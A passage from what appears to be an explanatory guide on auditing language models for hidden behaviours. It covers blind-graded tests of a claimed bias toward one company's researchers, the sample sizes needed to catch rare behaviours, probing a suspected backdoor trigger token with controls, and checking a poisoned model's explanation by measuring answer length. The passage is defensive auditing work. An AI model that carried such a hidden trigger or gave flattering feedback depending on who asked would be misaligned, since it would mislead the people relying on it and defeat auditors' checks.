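The auditor has to test an adapter's description in the same way, with the adapter removed. For a claim such as "I give only positive feedback to researchers from one company", the auditor can submit the same flawed essay under different affiliations to the suspect model, its base and an ordinary fine-tune. Graders who don't know which model wrote each reply can then compare the results. Rare behaviours require many prompts. For one that appears in 1% of relevant answers, the auditor needs about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance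 of seeing it at least once.

A candidate trigger token is easy to test but may be only part of the trigger. The auditor can add "ledger" to a range of prompts, try likely phrases that contain it, and do the same with unrelated words as a control. In the model whose backdoor had stopped working, this test would find nothing even though the token was correct.

A language model's explanation can often be tested with a measurement. If Astra's explanation is right and one model had learned to stop early, that model's answers should be shorter. Comparing the lengths of a few hundred answers from the poisoned and clean models would test this, though it wouldn't reveal the keyword that produces the gibberish.
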